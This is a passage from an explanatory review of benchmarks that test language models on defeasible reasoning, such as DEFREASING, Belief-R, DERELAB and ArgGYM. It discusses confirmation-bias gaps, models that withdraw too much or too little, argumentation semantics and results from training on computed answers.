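The models said yes at least about three-quarters of the time in all three cases, and those that did better on the first question tended to do worse on the second. Kirkpatrick and Sterken conclude that most of the models either confuse the two kinds of inference or read "cats" as "all cats". They also mention that some models may simply tend to say yes. The results for patterns with an exception are harder to interpret. If all dogs have tails and Chuck is a dog without one, the premises contradict each other, and everything follows from a contradiction only in formal logic.

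### Newer models

The newest models that Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested date from 2024. The two researchers recommended repeating the study with later models such as GPT-5, but nobody seems to have published a repeat.

There is a newer result for DEFREASING. According to *ArgGYM*, Qwen3.5-4B scored 70.0% on 2,392 of its items:

| Kind of evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Another cat that fits the rule | 5.4% |
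| A different animal with the same habit | 98.9% |
| A cat that breaks the rule | 99.7% |
| A different animal without the habit | 99.2% |
| Another habit of cats | 92.9% |

GPT-4o's results follow this pattern except in the second row. It would be strange for a model to treat koalas as support but not leopards, so the correct answer for the koala items in this run may have been "no impact". Confirming cases make up 31% of these items, so a model that answers "no impact" on all of them can't score above about 69%. Training Qwen3.5-4B on formal argument problems raised its score on the confirming cases to only 6.1%.

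A higher score on DEFREASING may not indicate better reasoning. Across 12 combinations of model and settings, those that did better on *ArgGYM*'s formal problems also tended to do better on LogicNMR (rank correlation 0.70) but slightly worse on DEFREASING (−0.38). With only 12 combinations, the negative correlation could be due to chance.

DEFREASING also controls only partly for world knowledge. It uses invented animals, but its rules are about real ones, so a model may have read, for example, that cats rarely sleep in trees. *DERELAB* (2026), which spreads its problems over several turns of conversation, uses invented words for the things it describes so that models can't answer from memory.

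Other recent tests use almost no everyday language. *ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) gave 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, small worlds of 9 to 12 objects described only by letters. Some of the objects break a default rule, and the model has to write one formula that identifies the exceptions in all the worlds. Any rule would hold if every object counted as an exception, so the formula should pick out as few objects as possible.

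The models that most often found a working formula marked about 1 to 1.5 more exceptions per world than the theoretical minimum. On new worlds built the same way, the excess roughly doubled in two of the three versions of the task, and in the third, many formulas stopped working. GPT-5.4 came closest to the minimum, but its formulas were very long and often failed on new worlds. It may have been describing the exceptions it had seen one by one without finding what they had in common.

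*ArgGYM*'s own problems are also mostly symbolic. In some, the model must work out which claims survive when several arguments attack one another. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 82.4% of *ArgGYM*'s problems, the best result of 18 models. Qwen3.5-27B solved 39.3%, though it had scored 90.3% on the everyday situations in δ-NLI. These two scores don't show that Qwen3.5-27B needs knowledge of the world to reason well, because the formal problems also involve longer chains of rules and an answer counts only if every part is right. On the questions about which claims survive, it averaged 88.7 out of 100 with partial credit but got every part right only 35.8% of the time.

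## Do models withdraw a conclusion when new evidence defeats it?

A δ-NLI label records whether an update strengthens or weakens a conclusion, but usually not whether a reasoner should withdraw it. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models withdraw conclusions when they should, using a dataset called Belief-R, based on a 1989 experiment by the psychologist Ruth Byrne. A reader learns that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. The obvious conclusion is that she will study late. A third sentence then adds that she will study late in the library if it stays open. Most people now say that she may or may not study there, because the library might close. If the third sentence instead says that she will study late if she has textbooks to read, they keep the conclusion, since textbooks are just another reason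 to go. Belief-R has 1,074 items in which the reader should withdraw the conclusion and 670 in which they should keep it. Five people labelled each problem, and the researchers kept those on which at least four agreed. A model's score is the average of its accuracies on the two kinds of item. The best of about 30 models scored about 50%, which a model could also get by never withdrawing a conclusion. Models that correctly withdrew more conclusions also tended to withdraw more that they should have kept.

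The wording of the question may explain some of these failures. In Belief-R, models must say what "necessarily had to follow" from the premises, and in deductive logic an extra premise cannot remove a conclusion. A model that still concludes that the woman will study late is therefore right under a literal reading of "necessarily". A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, behaved similarly in tests for *ArgGYM*, where it scored 49.9% on Belief-R and almost never withdrew a conclusion.

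In two benchmarks from 2026, a program writes the problems from formal rules and a formal engine computes the answers, so researchers can produce as many new items as they need without annotators.

### How a graph of rules becomes a conversation

*DERELAB*, published in August 2026, starts from a graph whose points stand for things or properties and whose links are facts or default rules. A program fills in the graph with invented names and ordinary properties, turns each link into a sentence, and shows the sentences to the model a few at a time.

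Here is an invented example in the same format. The model first reads that the Zibber is made of titanium, that titanium things are generally heavy, and that heavy things are generally kept on the floor. The hypothesis is that the Zibber is kept on the floor, and the correct answer at this point is "yes". The updates then arrive one by one:

| New information | Is the hypothesis supported? | Effect of the update |
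|---|---|---|
| The Zibber is blue. | yes | none |
| The Zibber is heavy. | yes | strengthens |
| The Zibber is an exception to the rule about heavy things. | no | weakens |
| The Zibber is not striped. | no | none |

After each update, the model answers both questions with a single word or label. The last update gives irrelevant information containing the word "not", to test whether the model reacts to the word itself. Other problems include two experts, one more reliable than the other. If the less reliable expert denies a rule and the more reliable one then confirms it, the model should withdraw the conclusion after the denial and restore it after the confirmation. If the more reliable expert confirms the rule first, the other's denial should not change the model's conclusion.

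A third of the conversations use chains of default rules like this one. The rest are about inheritance, in which a kind of thing takes on the properties of the broader kind it belongs to, unless the text states an exception. The kinds form a single line in half of the inheritance problems and a tree in the other half, where the model has to ignore exceptions that apply only to a neighbouring branch. In all the inheritance problems, the model answers only the question about the hypothesis.

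A program called the resolver computes the correct answer after each update, using only the links revealed so far. It first discards everything that is not on a route from the thing to the property in question. It then works along the remaining routes, settling each point before the next. A fact about the thing itself overrides anything inherited, and information about a narrower kind overrides information about a wider one. If two routes conflict and neither is more specific, the answer is "unknown". No person has to judge the items, and the researchers can make them harder by lengthening the chains or adding irrelevant facts.

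The standard test has 900 conversations with 18,390 questions, 11,230 of them from the default-rule problems. The researchers also tested eight models on 20 fresh sets of easy problems to check whether the scores depended on which problems the program happened to generate. The scores hardly varied from set to set.

### The gap between confirming and defeating updates

Psychologists use "confirmation bias" for people's tendency to accept evidence that supports what they already believe and resist evidence against it. To look for this in language models, the DERELAB researchers examined updates that arrived when the model's own last answer was "yes". A confirming update strengthens the hypothesis and a defeating update weakens it. The measure of bias is

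gap = accuracy after confirming updates − accuracy after defeating updates

On default rules, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was right after 97.0% of confirming updates and 3.5% of defeating ones, a gap of 93.5 percentage points. The researchers also report an odds ratio, which divides the odds of a right answer in the first case by the odds in the second:

(97.0 / 3.0) / (3.5 / 96.5) = 32.3 / 0.0363 ≈ 891

The odds ratio is less stable than the gap, because odds change quickly when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. If GPT-5.1 had been right after 94% of confirming updates, the gap would have shrunk by only 3 points, but the odds ratio would have halved to about 432.

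The table gives results on default rules for six of the nine models. It includes Qwen3-32B both with and without extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before answering. The last column shows how often a model ended with its initial answer on hypotheses whose correct answer changed during the conversation.

| Model | Right after confirming updates | Right after defeating updates | Defeating updates it called weakening | Kept its first answer |
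|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 64.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 80.3% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 95.4% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 85.1% | 18.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 97.0% | 4.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 95.4% | 96.1% | 73.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, extended thinking | 88.1% | 87.3% | 70.8% | 3.2% |

The researchers call confirmation bias "near-universal" among these models because the gap between accuracy on confirming and defeating updates was statistically significant in 17 of the 19 combinations of model and reasoning type they could test. But some of those gaps are tiny, and a large gap doesn't necessarily mean that a model underweights contrary evidence. After a confirming update, the right answer is normally the "yes" the model has just given. A program that ignored every update and repeated "yes" would score 100%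 on confirming updates and 0% on defeating ones, the largest gap possible.

Extended thinking reduced Qwen3-32B's gap on default rules from 67.0 points to 0.8. Most of the change came from better answers after defeating updates, though its accuracy after confirming updates also fell by more than 9 points. On inheritance, the gap fell from 29.5 points to 6.5. But GPT-5-mini, which also reasons before answering, had a gap of 66.8 points on default rules.

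### Calling an update weakening but keeping the conclusion

GPT-5-mini said that 95.4% of the defeating updates weakened the hypothesis, but it gave the right answer about the hypothesis after only 20.3% of them. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar mismatch. The researchers first took this to mean that the models understood the updates but failed to act on them.

The order of the questions complicates this interpretation. The models had always answered the question about the hypothesis first, so a model that had just changed its answer from "yes" to "no" could easily infer that the update had weakened the hypothesis. When the researchers retested six models with the question about the update first, Gemma 4 31B labeled only 26.4% of the defeating updates as weakening, down from 97.0%, and Qwen3-32B labeled 41.4%, down from 80.3%. Their earlier success with this label had evidently depended on answering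 the hypothesis question first.

The gap stayed about the same for Gemma 4 31B and grew for the other five models. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which had shown no gap in the original order, now had one of 25.9 points. The six models did not include GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, which had the widest mismatch. Those two had rarely answered "no" to the first question, so they can't have inferred the "weakening" label from that answer.

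### Is the right answer "no" or "unknown"?

A simpler explanation for GPT-5-mini is that it did withdraw the conclusion, but probably by switching to "unknown", which counts as wrong when the resolver's answer is "no". When the correct answer changed during a conversation, GPT-5-mini ended with its original answer only 2.0% of the time. That rate would be very unlikely if it had kept answering "yes" after four out of five defeating updates.

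The instructions also point to this explanation. For inheritance problems, they tell the model to answer "no" if the text explicitly blocks inheritance, and GPT-5-mini was then right after 99.7% of defeating updates and GPT-5.1 after 71.2%. For default rules, they ask whether the information supports the hypothesis, without defining "no" or "unknown". The researchers attribute the larger gaps on default rules to the greater variety of updates in those problems, which may also be true. Word choice can't explain all the results, since Gemma 4 26B-A4B and Llama 3.1 8B did worse after defeating updates on inheritance than on default rules. GPT-5.1 also failed to revise its first answer at all in 43.3% of the cases where it should have changed.

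"Unknown" is a sensible answer to many of these problems. If the Zibber is an exception to the rule that heavy things are kept on the floor, the reader no longer has a reason to think it is on the floor, but has no evidence that it is anywhere else. Pollock calls this kind of update an undercutting defeater, and the reader should go back to having no opinion. If the update were that the Zibber is not on the floor, the answer would be "no". But "no" is also a natural answer when the question is whether the information supports the hypothesis.

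Belief-R and LogicNMR follow a different convention. After a defeat, the right answer in Belief-R is that the woman may or may not study late, and in LogicNMR it is "unknown". A model that always withdrew conclusions in this way would do well on those two tests and badly on DERELAB's default rules. Counting "no" and "unknown" separately from "yes" would show how often a model had kept the conclusion. The researchers did not test people on DERELAB, so there is no evidence about which word most people would choose, or whether they would show a gap too.

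### Models that withdraw too much

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, found almost the opposite problem. In their simplest task, a model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has, the one with the highest score. Suppose A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and B has priority. The correct choice is B, and it remains B when the researchers withdraw the statement that B has priority, because B also has the highest score. In other items, someone else has the highest score, so the answer should change.

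Ten open-weight models always chose correctly before evidence was withdrawn. Afterwards, they were right on average 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. Having the models write a brief explanation before answering raised accuracy to 74.5% when the answer should stay the same. Telling them to check the remaining evidence helped less, adding 8.6 points on this task in the five models tested and about 3 points on average across four datasets. The models also tended to give up correct answers too readily on two collections of logic problems, but not on a set of short stories about changing situations.

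Some of the written explanations show the model treating the loss of a reason for choosing a candidate as a reason against choosing them. After learning that a candidate no longer had priority, the model excluded that candidate and chose the better of the other two. Park and colleagues distinguish between withdrawing a statement and asserting its opposite, which is also the difference between "unknown" and "no" in DERELAB.

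Both studies tested Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 8B, so models of the same generation can seem to revise too little in one test and too much in another. The difference may come from what the new sentence mentions. "Withdraw 'B has priority'" draws attention to B and sounds like a correction, whereas an exception somewhere along a chain of rules affects the hypothesis only if the model traces the consequences. *DeltaLogic* (2026), which makes small edits to the premises of logic problems, reports both kinds of error, with some small models keeping their old answers and others switching to uncertain ones. A model that withdrew every conclusion would score well on a test made up only of defeating updates.

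### Arguments, attacks and preferences

In DERELAB, the model mostly has to decide whether one conclusion still stands. ArgGYM tests a wider range of skills, including finding the weak point in an argument and repairing it. Its problems use a formal system called ASPIC+, in which an argument derives a claim from premises using rules. Some rules are strict, meaning they have no exceptions, while others are defeasible.

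The two men on the hillside can illustrate the system. One argument is that the men are holding pitchforks, and people holding pitchforks are usually farmers, so the men are farmers. Another is that they are studying a tour map, and people who study tour maps are usually not farmers, so they are not farmers. These two arguments rebut each other, in Pollock's sense. The second argument is undercut if the men have just found the map on the path, because their looking at it is then no longer a sign that they are not farmers. ASPIC+ adds a third kind of attack, undermining, which disputes a premise, for example by pointing out that the pitchforks are really rakes.

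Preferences decide whether an undermining or rebutting attack succeeds. If the rule about maps is stronger than the rule about pitchforks, the map argument defeats the pitchfork argument but not the other way round. The engine first accepts every argument that nothing defeats and rejects the arguments those defeat. It then accepts any argument whose defeaters have all been rejected, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. A claim is justified if an accepted argument supports it, overruled if every argument for it has been defeated, and otherwise undecided.

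| What the problem contains | The men are farmers | The men are not farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Both arguments, neither rule preferred | undecided | undecided |
| The same, with the map rule preferred | overruled | justified |
| The same, and the men have just found the map | justified | overruled |

In the last row, nothing attacks the argument about finding the map, so the engine accepts it and rejects the map argument. That leaves the pitchfork argument without a defeater, so the engine restores its conclusion. ArgGYM's problems work the same way but have many more rules, and almost all use meaningless codes such as "ko9" and "ls2" instead of farmers and maps.

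### The twelve tasks and the scores

The fixed test has 1,440 problems, 120 for each of twelve tasks. In the first six tasks, the model analyses a set of arguments or writes one out from a description. In the last six, it has to change the set to bring about a requested result. The table shows the share of problems solved completely by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at medium reasoning effort and by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at high effort:

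| Task | What the model has to do | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalisation | turn an English description into premises and rules | 98.3% | 67.5% |
| Claim chain | list everything that supports a claim, in a workable order | 88.3% | 60.0% |
| Defeat diagnosis | find where and how the support for a claim fails | 57.5% | 50.8% |
| Claim status | label claims justified, overruled or undecided | 63.3% | 34.2% |
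| Semantics | judge claims under a stated definition of acceptance | 92.5% | 15.8% |
| Perturbation | predict which claims change status after an update | 84.2% | 46.7% |
| Preferences | add preferences that produce the requested statuses | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Counterargument | overrule a claim and justify its opposite | 76.7% | 34.2% |
| Counterargument, strict rules allowed | do the same with an extra kind of rule available | 31.7% | 13.3% |
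| Attack | overrule a justified claim | 98.3% | 32.5% |
| Defence | justify a claim that is under attack | 90.8% | 54.2% |
| Attack and defence | overrule one claim and justify another | 94.2% | 70.8% |
| **All tasks** | | **77.8%** | **45.0%** |

At high effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 82.4% of the problems, the most of any model. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 62.9% and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B solved 29.0%. Even Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse on the largest problems, and its success rate fell from 88.1% on the first five of the 15 levels to 76.5% on the last five.

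Tasks that involve changing the arguments have no single correct answer. The engine adds the model's rules and preferences to the problem, recomputes the statuses and accepts any permitted change that gives the requested result without a contradiction. Nobody has to rate the answers, whereas people had to rate the weakeners that models wrote for δ-NLI. But an answer fails if it has more than twice as many lines as the shortest solution the generator found. Allowing strict rules makes a shorter solution possible and so lowers the limit, which may be one reason why models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse when they had more options.

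The researchers also checked whether models were failing only because of the answer format. Of 11,671 failed answers to the first six tasks, from 20 combinations of model and settings, only six had the right content in the wrong layout, while 82.6% contained at least one wrong judgement. Models misjudged a claim's status more often when the chain of reasoning was long, and most also did so more often when the correct status was "undecided".

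### Training on computed answers

Because the engine can mark any number of new problems, researchers can also use it for training. They gave Qwen3.5-4B freshly generated problems and rewarded it for solving them, with partial credit on four of the analysis tasks. They then tested it on 1,440 ArgGYM problems that it had not trained on, and on other benchmarks:

| Test | Before training | After training |
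|---|---|---|
| ArgGYM, all tasks | 20.4% | 53.3% |
| ArgGYM, the six tasks that change the arguments | 24.4% | 80.0% |
| ArgGYM, the other six tasks | 16.4% | 26.6% |
| ArgGYM, levels harder than any in training | 6.2% | 38.4% |
| BoardgameQA | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| LogicNMR | 94.1% | 95.5% |
| δ-NLI | 82.4% | 84.4% |
| DEFREASING | 70.0% | 70.2% |
| Belief-R | 49.9% | 49.6% |
| LogicBench | 84.4% | 84.2% |

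The improvement on harder levels shows that the model had learned more than the answers to particular problems. But it had become much better at constructing successful attacks and defences than at analysing which claims stand. It also failed to learn problems that required a preference between premises. It almost never solved these by chance, and only 1 of its 2,480 attempts during training earned the reward.

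Outside ArgGYM, the clearest gains on tests of rule-based reasoning were on BoardgameQA and LogicNMR, which state their rules, exceptions or priorities explicitly. On LogicBench, a collection of logic questions, the overall score hardly changed, but accuracy fell by 2.0 points on the 440 yes-or-no questions about non-monotonic reasoning. Training made no difference to results on Belief-R, where the model has to infer, without being told, that a closed library would stop the woman from studying there. These results come from one training run of one small model, so training with a larger model or a different reward might transfer better.

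### What exact answers gain and lose

Unlike the answers in older benchmarks, computed answers don't depend on a crowdworker's intention or a narrow majority vote. Using new problems also reduces the risk of contamination. Computed answers are easy to check, too. ArgGYM ran all its problems through a second, independently written engine, and the two engines agreed on every status in 11,400 evaluations.

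The two engines agreed because they followed the same conventions, but which conventions are right is open to debate. One convention governs how to compare arguments with several steps. Under the "last-link" rule, the engine normally compares only the final defeasible rules of the two arguments, while under "weakest-link" it also considers earlier steps and premises. The same arguments can therefore have different correct answers under the two rules. ArgGYM's problems state which rule applies, and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 92.9% of the last-link problems but 71.8% of the weakest-link ones. A low score on the weakest-link problems shows difficulty applying a stated convention, which is different from drawing a conclusion that people would find unreasonable.

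More importantly, ArgGYM and LogicNMR both leave out the knowledge of which exceptions matter. To put the falling glass example into ArgGYM, someone would have to write a rule that landing on laundry blocks the inference from falling to breaking. An ordinary program can then work out the rest, as the engine that scores the test does, but it could not have supplied the rule. Human writers supplied this kind of knowledge for δ-NLI, which led to some disputed labels.

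DERELAB's invented names only partly remove prior knowledge from the problems, because the properties attached to them are often ordinary. When the researchers replaced these names with those of real objects and kept the rules the same, seven models showed no consistent change on default rules or single-line inheritance. All seven did better on the branching problems, however, and Gemma 4 12B's accuracy rose from 65.9% to 90.1%. Some of the difficulty of the branching problems may therefore have come from keeping track of unfamiliar words.

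Across 12 combinations of model and settings, those that did better on the formal problems in ArgGYM also tended to do better on the everyday ones in δ-NLI, with a rank correlation of 0.82. But larger models tend to do better on both, so the correlation doesn't show that the two tests measure the same skill.

There are no published results on either benchmark for the strongest public models of late 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4). ArgGYM's tests covered Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS models, but no Claude model and none of OpenAI's proprietary ones. DERELAB's covered GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini and open models from the Gemma 4, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, and the researchers tested it without extended reasoning, so its 3.5% result is a poor guide to how current models perform with extended reasoning.
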